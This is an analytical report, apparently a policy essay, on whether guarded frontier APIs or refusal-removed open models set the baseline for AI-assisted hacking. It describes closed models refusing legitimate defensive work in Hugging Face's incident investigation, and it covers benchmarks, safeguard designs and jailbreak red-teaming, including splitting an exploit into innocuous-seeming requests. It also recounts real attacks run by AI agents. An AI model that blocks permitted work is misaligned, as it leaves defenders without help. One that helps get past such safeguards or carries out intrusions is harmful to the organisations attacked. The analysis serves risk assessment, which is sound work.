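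Shao and colleagues then varied the settings that control how a model generates text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 32 to 34 of the 50 tasks with most randomness settings and 38 with the best one. One change had a larger effect on GPT-4.1, halving its score from 20 tasks to 10. They varied the settings only for these two closed models, so the open ones might also have gained a few tasks from better settings. But the best open model, Qwen3, trailed Claude by 24 tasks, much more than Claude gained from its best settings.

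Qwen3 cost $0.04 on average against Claude's $1.16, so an attacker could run Qwen3 29 times for the price of one Claude run. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether the extra tries would close the gap. They might on the easier tasks, but Qwen3 solved fewer than 10% of the hardest ones, and many of those may have been beyond it altogether.

They also disagree with OpenAI about why agents fail. They had an AI judge sort the failures into 21 categories, and the most common was a lack of security knowledge, followed by failure to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Problems with dividing up the work were rare. The disagreement may come partly from the models, since gpt-oss had already received extensive agent training, and partly from the framework, which handled some of the planning.

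But another of their results is closer to OpenAI's explanation. When the judge scored each run for separate skills, successful and failed runs differed little in how well the model understood the flaw, but much more in how well it carried out the exploit, used its time and adapted to surprises. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercially available models on ten realistic tasks and found something similar. The best model completed 35% of the intermediate steps on average, and the models were weakest where they had to discover something unusual or adapt over a long task.

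### Whether closed models gain as much

Closed models also do better in a good framework. Dhakal and colleagues ran GPT-5 in three general coding agents, none of them designed for hacking. On the first pass, it solved 70 of the 104 tasks with the best agent and 57 and 58 with the other two. Extra security instructions didn't improve the best result, but newer GPT models solved many more tasks in the same agent. Dhakal and colleagues accept that specialised hacking frameworks can help, but argue that published comparisons often exaggerate their value by changing the model at the same time.

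*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) separates the framework's effect from the model's in an authorised attack on real systems. Its framework, ARTEMIS, kept agents working for 16 hours, while the other frameworks couldn't sustain 10. Two versions of ARTEMIS built on different closed models reported the same number of flaws, but one performed significantly better, which the study attributes to the models' knowledge of security.

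Direct comparisons of how much open and closed models gain from a framework come from fields other than security. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5% when it moved from a general framework to Anthropic's own. Two open models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, improved by 10.6% and 8.6% in the same framework. This suggests that companies have an advantage when they build the model and framework together, although the comparison covered only ten scenarios.

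*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) found smaller effects when it tested three open models in three frameworks on 65 programming tasks. On average, the best and worst frameworks differed by 3.3 points, a gap that could be due to chance, while the best and worst models differed by 12.7. The best framework also depended on the model, so a test that uses one framework for every model may favour some models over others.

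These results count against the idea that frameworks help open models catch up with closed ones, but none of them compares the two groups' gains on hacking tasks.

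## How much hacking capability frontier APIs release

The closed models' scores in most of these comparisons don't show what an ordinary customer gets. Kimi K3 scored far below closed models on ExploitBench, for instance, but UK AISI and CAISI ran those closed models without the system-level safeguards of the public versions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's warning that its GPT-5.5 results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get either.

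### Three versions of one model

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights. Fable 5.1 is for the general public, and Mythos 5.1, which has some safeguards relaxed, is for vetted people and organisations. All the hacking scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models come from Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month, with different levels of access under one name. The company rates Astra as its first model able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance. The exploit results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come from the version for Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, which is "not the default production configuration".

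| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version behind the published hacking scores | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off | Astra with Daybreak Blue access |
| Version for vetted users | Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations; Opus 5 for verified security professionals | Astra for a small group of testers, then for Daybreak Blue users |
| Version for everyone else | Fable 5.1, which passes most hacking requests to an older model | Astra, which refuses advanced hacking requests |

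At both companies, the tested version is close to the one vetted users get. The headline score is therefore a fair guide to what a vetted user could achieve, but only an upper limit for everyone else.

Access also varies among vetted users. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets vetted security professionals do legitimate offensive work without the cyber safeguards. At the start of September, the program covered Opus 5 but not yet Mythos 5.1. In a test of exploits for an outdated version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. tbreak reports that Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* finds that Google also keeps its most capable hacking configuration behind a separate level of access.

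Customers who have not been vetted can still benefit from Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, an Anthropic product that any customer on the Enterprise plan can use. Claude Security uses the model to scan a company's code and suggest repairs for a person to review.

OpenAI also varies the public version by account. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

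### What the public version does with a hacking request

Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5.1 in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity checks all traffic and sends anything that seems related to hacking to a separate language model. The probe's and the language model's verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request instead.

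In June, Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Fable 5, the predecessor to Fable 5.1, with flagged requests blocked outright instead of passed to Opus 4.8. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much hacking capability the cyber safeguards withhold. Fable 5 made no progress on any of the tests, although the same weights without those safeguards, sold as Mythos 5, were the most capable Anthropic had tested. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 when flagged requests were passed to that model. In September, it described Fable 5.1's results as "nearly identical" to those of Opus 4.8.

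A simple formula shows what determines a customer's result. If the strong model would solve a share a of the tasks, the older model would solve a share b, and the classifiers catch a share c, then

success rate = (1 − c) × a + c × b

Suppose, hypothetically, that the strong model solves 50% of tasks and the older one 10%. If the classifiers catch everything, the customer gets 10%. If the customer finds a way to get half the tasks past the classifiers, the figure rises to 30%. The formula assumes that the classifiers catch a task completely or not at all. Anthropic's tests suggest that c, the share of tasks caught, is close to 1 when nobody tries to evade the safeguards. It could be lower against an attacker, who would try to evade them, as Anthropic's testers did not.

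Someone who downloads the open model GLM-5.3 probably gets more help with exploits than a Fable 5.1 customer who doesn't try to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 at writing exploits but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview is presumably well ahead of Opus 4.8 too. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in tests by Fasano and colleagues. The comparison with Fable 5.1 combines results from different tests, and it may not hold for long attacks on networks, where GLM-5.3 is much weaker.

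The safeguards don't block all security work. Any user can have Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic thinks people who search compiled programs are more often attackers without access to the source. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also blocks only some security work. The public version of Astra reviews code for security and writes patches, but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw.

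Anthropic lets everyone search source code for flaws but mostly withholds the ability to exploit them, which is where its best model stands out. In Anthropic's test on open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash-causing flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so the stronger model had no advantage in finding flaws. It was much better at exploiting them, gaining the most serious kind of control over the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Attackers still benefit from being able to search, since anyone can download an open-source program's code and look for flaws in it.

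### The missing number

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the jailbreak test prompts described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models, which makes those models look worse. But the tests ran on the model alone. Customers also face classifiers and monitoring, so the complete system should be harder to get past than the refusal rate indicates.

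A refusal rate also can't be converted into a rate of successful attacks. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting a harmful answer, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one. But an attack that required ten harmful answers, with one try at each, would almost never succeed. Real attacks fall between these cases, and OpenAI may close the account before the attacker has finished. In a harder OpenAI test, the attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt, but this test also scores the model's answers rather than completed attacks.

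Anthropic runs an internal test that counts completed tasks. An automated attacker has to achieve a concrete goal in an isolated environment, and a program checks whether it did. The attacker can call the public model up to 400 times and try another approach whenever the safeguards block it. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5. But when Anthropic reported on this test in June, it described the tasks as mostly simple and not representative of real use. The attacker is also a capable model without refusals, so some of its successes may come more from its own skill than from Fable's. Anthropic also compares the public models only with one another, when the useful comparison would be with the same model with its safeguards off.

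Nobody appears to have published the share of a frontier model's full hacking performance that an attacker can recover from the public version by trying to evade its safeguards. This is the main number missing from the dispute about the public baseline. A tester could measure it by running the same attack tasks twice, first on the model with safeguards off and then on the public version. In the second run, skilled people would try to complete the tasks on a fixed budget of time and money while the provider monitored and closed accounts as usual.

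On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 built 222 full exploits in 410 runs. GLM-5.3 had 50 successes, also in 410 attempts, so the two figures probably come from the same test. If so, an attacker would have to recover more than about 23% of Mythos 5.1's performance for it to be a better choice than GLM-5.3. Irregular's long scenarios, though not strictly comparable, give a similar threshold, roughly a quarter.

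Below that share, the free model would be the better tool for these tasks, even though the closed one is several times as capable. The threshold will also change as models improve. If the next open model doubled GLM-5.3's score and the closed models did not improve, an attacker would need to recover almost half.

### How well the safeguards hold

AISI's red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single technique that works across many requests. It got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied, including in tests where the model worked as an agent over several turns. At least for people with AISI's expertise, the recoverable share of GPT-5.5's hacking capability was therefore well above zero, though getting prohibited answers is easier than completing an attack.

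Fable 5 did better. Anthropic offered outsiders a reward for breaking its safeguards, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made progress towards one during a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it's probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use them at scale. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days.

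That is a reasonable plan against someone who wants to attack thousands of companies, since Anthropic would have many chances to notice. It offers less protection against a patient group with a single target.

Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack its safeguards. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It sent over 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Fable 5.1 blocked the requests that stated the real objective, but in ten sessions it answered requests for pieces of the work that each seemed defensive or educational, which Anthropic's rules allow. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts of the attack.

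A stricter classifier would be a poor solution, because it would also stop the many people who ask for such pieces for honest reasons. Anthropic plays down the four cases because the testers had to do a lot of work by hand, their methods were specific to each task, and it expects less capable models could do about as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added nothing to what an attacker already had. But if that expectation is wrong, an attacker could get further with a guarded closed model and an unguarded open one together than with either alone, and the public baseline would be higher than either side of the dispute assumes.

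The other contractors got less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got no working exploits in 24 scenarios and useful information from only 2 of 200 questions.

These are good results, but the tests were short. Seventy-four hours is less than two working weeks for one person, and a well-funded group could spend months. Trajectory Labs also used documented flaws, which are a limited guide to how the safeguards would handle an attempt to exploit a new one.

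Someone who steals a vetted user's account wouldn't need to get past most of these safeguards. The provider would have to rely mainly on monitoring and the model's own refusals. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Safeguards also withhold capability from defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 when it investigated the break-in to its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events. Investigators used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days.

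The closed models Hugging Face tried first blocked its investigation because the work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

Hugging Face didn't name the closed models at first. Fortune (2026) reports that a later account identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The models evidently did some of it, but an investigation with large gaps isn't much use to a company still trying to find out what the intruder took.

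GLM-5.2 complied with the requests, though it wasn't the stronger model. Hugging Face used the version Z.ai had published, without having to remove its refusals. An attacker could presumably have used the same version to make sense of stolen data.

The attack came from a combination of OpenAI models that included GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face didn't know this in mid-July, and thought the attack could have come from either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI later tested its safeguards against the incident and concluded that those on its public products at the time would have prevented it, though it has an interest in reaching that conclusion. If that conclusion is right, the break-in shows what closed models can do without their usual safeguards, but is weak evidence of what the public could have done with those models.

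Vetted access might have spared Hugging Face some of the trouble. Anthropic's verification programme already existed in June, but Hugging Face doesn't say whether it had applied. A company that applies only after a break-in loses time, and even approved access means sending stolen credentials to another company's servers. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before they need it. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

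The advice suits a company whose business is hosting open models, but developers of closed models also acknowledge the problem. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That average covers all customers, most of whom presumably never do security work, so the rate for investigators must be much higher. Anthropic has since adjusted the classifiers to interfere less with incident response, containment and the repair of known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere more with users' work at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including some with no apparent connection to security.

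David Sacks used the episode to argue that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also cited one developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. His argument is convincing for repairing bugs and reading logs, where refused customers mostly switch to an open model. It doesn't extend to advanced exploits, because Mythos 5.1 can build several times as many as the best open model, so refusing those requests withholds a capability that people can't yet download.

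## What attackers and security testers are seen to use

Attackers have used closed models, models hijacked from other people, and local models with their refusals removed. The best-documented cases involve closed models, but misuse of closed models is also the easiest to notice.

### Attacks with closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. The model still had its refusals, but the group found ways around them. Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring its own service, so it could also see where the agent had failed, such as when Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work.

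Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents ran parts of the attack directly while people chose the targets and reviewed the results, according to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*. One group took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, and Anthropic attributes nearly all of that work to agents. The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* (2026) also describes an espionage group with links to the Russian state, whose planning, reconnaissance and live operations covered more than 20 organisations, including ministries and embassies. Anthropic could link operations like these to accounts on its own service, and it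 banned accounts linked to attackers.

The attackers did serious damage without the best closed model. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no hacking case that involved its stronger Fable or Mythos models. Fable's stricter safeguards may have worked, but attackers also had little time to use Fable 5 before August, because it came out in June and was then unavailable for about three weeks. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

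Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security group, collected the logs that applications such as Claude Code and Gemini leave on the computers where people run them. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Talos published in August 2026, concludes that safeguards gave little protection, because most attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated methods.

The attackers' results depended heavily on their own skill. One person with little grasp of programming got a working tool for flooding targets with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. The model began to resist only after it had supplied the basic tool. A more capable operator, who kept notes in French, used AI to develop software that steals passwords and source code. The stolen files included material from 54 targets. In another case, attackers used a toolkit of specialised agents to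 break into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that the model had refused anything. An operator who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese had much less success. Their agent tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Some of this operator's work may have been legitimate testing.

Talos published these cases only two months after Fable 5's release and before GPT-6 Astra's, so they provide little evidence about the strictest safeguards now in use.

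### Hijacked models

Some attackers use a model that somebody else is paying for. In the summer of 2026, Symantec used a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers, to catch an agent built for this. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the decoy posed as an unprotected AI service. The agent's unidentified operators mistook it for a working model and sent it their complete instructions.

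According to those instructions, the model was to search for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attackers. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The agent looked for any model it could reach, including privately run model servers left open to the internet and company systems that pass requests on to a paid account with a closed model. The operators hadn't removed any refusals themselves, but they evidently expected some, because their instructions included text meant to overcome a commercial model's refusals.

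Nobody knows what the agent achieved elsewhere. Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions but didn't carry them out. It also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were attempts to find open model servers, use stolen access keys or locate exposed settings files. That total covers everyone who contacted the decoy, so it measures general interest in hijacking models, not the reach of this agent.

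Other decoys have attracted similar visitors. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who tried to run offensive tools on the company's decoy servers between March and May 2026. Two used frameworks for autonomous security testing, and the third used an OpenAI coding agent with added instructions meant to suppress refusals. The security firm GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its decoy between October 2025 and January 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that these included large-scale probing for access to commercial models from OpenAI, Google and others.

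Hijacking makes cost less of an obstacle because the victim pays. It also weakens account bans, since the provider would ban the victim's account and the attacker could move to another. But it doesn't remove the other safeguards on a frontier API. A request sent with a stolen key still passes through the provider's classifiers, unless the key belongs to a customer with special access. An attacker who hijacks a private server avoids those classifiers but has to use whatever model the owner installed.

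### Models on exposed servers

Those installed models are mostly small. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys searched the internet for 293 days for computers running a popular program for hosting models on one's own hardware. By default, only the computer's own user can reach the model, so the search found machines whose owners had opened them to outside connections, deliberately or by mistake. It found 175,108 of them in 130 countries, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026).

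The researchers saw 36% of the machines just once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity they recorded. Nearly half the machines advertised that their models could use tools, which an agent needs. The most common models belonged to the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the largest group, at 26% of machines, and most of the models were heavily compressed. In David and Gervais's tests, models of 7 and 8 billion parameters never produced proof of a working attack. The exposed machines therefore give attackers a lot of free computing power, but probably don't add much skill.

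At least 201 machines, only about 0.1% of the total, ran models with standard "uncensored" instructions intended to switch off refusals. SentinelLABS calls this a minimum because the researchers could read the instructions only where a server revealed them. The figure also doesn't count models with refusals removed in the usual sense, since an instruction to ignore safety training leaves the model's weights unchanged and the model may refuse anyway. An abliterated model needs no such instruction, so the count could have missed it.

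According to the Reuters story on the study, carried by Newsmax, the researchers could see the instructions for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm. That is just under 2% of all the models observed, though the share could be higher or lower among the instructions they couldn't see. The harms include hate speech, scams and violent content as well as hacking, so the share relevant to hacking agents must be smaller.

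Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people are using this spare capacity for all kinds of purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". He may be right, but the published figures describe how people had set up their servers, not what anyone asked the models to do. The study also reveals little about careful attackers, who would keep their own servers closed.

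### Two operators who changed models

The clearest case of an attack with refusal-removed models is in Acronis' *BOSSAI* from November 2026, which describes a system of 12 AI agents that one person, apparently based in Taiwan, used against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that Acronis found the system on a misconfigured server that the operator had left open. The server held more than 90,000 files and about 9 GB of logs, including the operator's chat histories, so Acronis could see which kinds of model the operator had tried and how they had responded.

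The operator used closed commercial models to help build the system, and may have tried them first, but they refused every request to find or exploit a flaw. Several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Open models from Chinese companies also refused, some with explanations of computer-crime law. The operator then had to rely on abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed, for the attacks. These ran locally, and Acronis describes them as less effective and short of computing resources.

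Acronis confirmed that some of those attacks breached universities and emergency services and stole medical and personal data. In Taipei, the agents extracted case records from the emergency dispatch system, and a fire department's patient-care platform exposed heart readings and ambulance video. The agents also collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. In Thailand, they identified 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three, according to Cybernews. Only a small share of the hundreds of targets were breached, but one person using second-best models still did serious harm.

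The agents also made many mistakes and produced more output than one person could easily check. With refusals removed, the models would attack, but they still misjudged what the operator wanted. The operator had told them not to interrupt with questions, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their assignment.

That the open models refused at all is somewhat surprising, given how little refusals hindered the government testers. The requests may explain the difference, since GLM-5.2 refused CAISI mainly when a request was openly malicious. The BOSSAI operator was targeting real organisations and may have made that obvious. If so, removing refusals helps a clumsy attacker more than the government tests suggest. Acronis also does not establish whether the commercial models would have kept refusing if the operator had tried harder to deceive them.

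Talos found a second operator who changed models after a refusal. The operator, who wrote in Spanish, was looking for flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade the first model, the operator switched to an "uncensored" one, which did the work without refusing. The operator's agent found real flaws in several applications and, in at least one case, copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records. Talos learned this from files the operator left behind, including the agent's work diary. Talos doesn't name the second model or say whether it ran locally, so although the uncensored model was useful to the operator, it may not have been a downloaded one.

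After the two operators switched, BOSSAI's abliterated models performed worse than the models they replaced, while the Spanish-speaking operator's replacement worked quickly and well. The targets may explain the difference. Some of the Telegram applications had elementary flaws, such as a developer mode that let anyone skip the login, and a more capable model would have had little advantage against such weak targets.

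The BOSSAI operator could build a complicated system of agents but couldn't get a commercial model to attack anything, while other people in the Talos study got ordinary cloud models to help with similar work. Technical skill evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to get past a model's refusals.

### Demand from testers

Some of the demand for models without refusals comes from professional security testers and people learning to do that work. In September 2026, the Californian start-up Abliteration AI began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company markets it for offensive security work and for testing other AI agents. Customers use it through a browser or an API.

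GLM-5.3, which CAISI rated the best open model for hacking, is much stronger than the models on most exposed servers. Abliteration AI claims that its altered version of GLM-5.3 keeps all the original's reasoning, coding and agent skills. The claim may be true, but it needs an independent test, because the altered Llama that David and Gervais tested lost most of its ability to use tools.

Customers may be paying mostly for convenience. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past the original GLM-5.3's safeguards, and succeeded in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the method. A customer who would have got past the safeguards anyway saves some effort, while one like the BOSSAI operator might gain much more. The service also runs the very large model for its customers, which would have solved one of the BOSSAI operator's main problems, a lack of computing power.

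The company's co-founder, who goes by Devon, argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that some security firms agree such models are useful for advanced testing, while others would rather train an existing model. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to sociopaths and predicts that people will use them to do harm. The investor and podcaster Ejaaz Amahadeen expects a grey market in which other companies sell similar versions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is alarmed that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

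Critics are right that Abliteration AI's service makes a strong model easier to misuse, but hosting the model also lets the company intervene, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. The company runs the model on servers it controls and does not offer its modified weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). It could therefore check who its customers are, look for signs of an attack and close accounts. It already blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. SC Media adds that the company offers an optional moderation layer and is working on ways to prevent violence, but has no robust identity checks yet.

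The company is unlikely to use this control against hackers, because its product's main attraction is that the model doesn't refuse requests. A law could require more. Adam Hadley, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, proposes obligations that would cover companies that run models for others. These would help against customers who can't or won't run the model themselves, but would do less against a skilled attacker, who can alter GLM-5.3 privately or download one of the other altered versions that Fame Systems mentions.

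Pagac, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a more modest academic project in *VenomX*. They built an assistant for security testers at Drake University around a locally run model with its refusals removed. They argue that security testing is slow and depends on scarce experts, and that refusals get in the way of legitimate research. A local model also has no usage fees and is not bound by a provider's content rules. The assistant worked through attacks from start to finish on deliberately vulnerable computers on an isolated network, and a person had to approve every attempt to exploit a flaw.

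The project shows that university students can build a working assistant of this kind, but not how well it would do against a real company. Because of the approval step, the assistant's successes also weren't fully autonomous.

### Why the known cases favour closed models

The cases came to light in very different ways:

| Case | Model used for the attack | Refusals removed? | How investigators knew |
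|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | No | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Theft of data from about 200 customers of a software provider | Claude | No | Anthropic investigated activity on its own service |
| Attacks on Telegram applications | An unnamed model, after another refused | Yes, by an unknown method | Talos recovered files left by the operator |
| BOSSAI | Local models, after commercial and open models refused | Yes | Acronis found an exposed server |
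| Symantec's captured agent | Any model it could hijack | Not by the operators | The operators sent their instructions to a decoy |

A closed model's developer can see who uses it and for what, as the Combating Terrorism Center points out. The developer can also search old conversations for similar activity and publish what it finds. Developers of open-weight models do not know how people use them, according to NPR. If an attacker runs the model on their own computer, the conversation may never leave that computer. Investigators then see it only if they seize the computer or the attacker makes a mistake.

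A victim's records usually don't show which model the attacker used. In July 2026, in a separate case from BOSSAI, a nearly autonomous attack hit Taiwan's government. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. An organisation can establish facts like these from its own logs without identifying the model. Until someone identifies it, the attack can't count as evidence for either baseline.

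How far this distorts the picture depends on how much more visible one kind of attack is. If investigators publicly identify a share v of the attacks of each kind, then

known closed / known local = (actual closed / actual local) × (v closed / v local)

Suppose that attackers use closed models in 1,000 attacks and local models in another 1,000. If one in 20 of the closed-model attacks becomes public but only one in 500 of the local ones, the public will hear of 50 closed-model attacks and two local ones. Readers might conclude that attackers choose closed models 25 times as often, even though they choose both equally often. Nobody knows the real rates at which attacks of each kind become public, so we can't work out from the published cases what share of attackers use local models.

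The Talos sample has a similar bias, even though it doesn't come from a provider. Talos collected logs from applications that mostly connect to cloud models, so attackers who used only local models were less likely to be in the sample. Talos could see the Spanish-speaking operator's switch to an uncensored model because files from the whole operation had been left behind.

The bias also affects how dangerous each kind of model looks. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical misuse. BOSSAI became public because its operator left a server open, and a more careful operator with the same models might have achieved more without anyone noticing. Comparing Anthropic's cases with BOSSAI therefore probably exaggerates how much more damage attackers can do with closed models.

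A few cases are enough to show that an attack is possible, however common such attacks are. Attackers have used closed models that still had their refusals to break into organisations, so those models belong in the public baseline for at least some people. BOSSAI shows that someone can also breach real organisations while relying on local abliterated models for the attack work.

The two operators who changed models are especially informative because each tried both kinds on the same project. Their cases suggest that refusals on closed models do stop some people, and that a model without refusals can then allow the operation to continue. BOSSAI also suggests that the replacement can be noticeably worse. The comparison is imperfect because the local models had less computing power and Acronis can't show how the commercial models would have performed if they hadn't refused. It is still better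 evidence than a count of published cases, which mixes different attackers, targets and chances of discovery.

Both operators had tried a model with refusals before they switched. They may have preferred it, or it may only have been easier to set up. An attacker who valued secrecy might have started with a local model, and would also have been harder to catch.

None of these attacks is known to have used a refusal-removed copy of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or a similarly strong open model. This is weak evidence that attackers aren't using such copies, because GLM-5.3 came out only in August 2026 and a private copy would leave investigators little to find. Exposed or seized servers are the most promising source of better evidence, because investigators can identify the model, open or closed, from the logs.

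## Choosing a baseline for a risk assessment

For a given actor, the public baseline is the highest success rate among the systems that the actor can reach, afford and keep using. A system is a model with its framework and any safeguards. Part of the dispute over whether frontier APIs or unrestricted open models set the baseline can then be settled by calculation, but nobody appears to have published one of the numbers required.

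### When an open model is the better choice

Suppose a closed model succeeds in a share p of its runs with the safeguards off, and the safeguards stop a share b of the runs that a customer attempts. The customer's success rate is then roughly

(1 − b) × p

An open model that succeeds in a share q of its runs does better when

b > 1 − q/p

On the 32-step cyber range, the strongest closed model succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with its safeguards off, and Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10. At those rates, the safeguards would have to stop about 86% of runs before Kimi K3 became the better choice for a customer. If they stopped half, the customer would still succeed 35% of the time with the closed model. The exploit tests of Mythos 5.1 and GLM-5.3 imply a threshold of about 77%.

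The 86% is only an illustration, because ten runs per model are too few to estimate the success rates precisely. True success rates of 60% and 30% could easily have produced these results and would put the threshold at 50%. So could rates of 80% and 2%, which would put it at 97.5%. A common approximate method gives a 95% confidence interval for the threshold of 4% to 98%. With 100 runs per model and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 74% to 92%. The closed model's measured success rate is also probably a little high. UK AISI and CAISI report that four publicly released closed models had completed the range, and picking the one with the best record favours a model that was lucky in its ten runs.

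The formula also assumes that safeguards are equally likely to stop runs that would have succeeded and runs that would have failed. But a classifier has more to recognise in a run that gets further into an attack, so the safeguards may mostly stop runs that would have succeeded. The customer would then get fewer successful runs than the formula predicts.

### Bans, mixed tools and money

A provider that blocks a run may also close the account. Suppose it does so permanently the first time it blocks a run, and that the customer can otherwise keep trying. The chance of ever succeeding is

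(1 − b)p / ((1 − b)p + b)

If the safeguards stop half the runs, a customer who gets only one account has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once before being banned. Nobody can ban the owner of a downloaded Kimi K3, and ten independent runs at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten runs with Kimi K3 become the better choice once the safeguards stop 27% of the customer's runs, compared with 86% if the customer could not be banned.

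However, a closed model that blocks some requests can still raise an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker can continue with an open model, as testers from Trajectory Labs did when they combined Fable 5.1's answers with those of a less capable model. If every blocked run starts again on Kimi K3, the success rate is (1 − b)p + bq, where b is the share of runs blocked, p is the closed model's success rate on unblocked runs, and q is Kimi K3's success rate. At the 86% threshold, where either model alone would succeed 10% of the time, the pair succeeds about 19% of the time. The pair therefore also belongs in the comparison, though its user still shows part of the attack to a provider.

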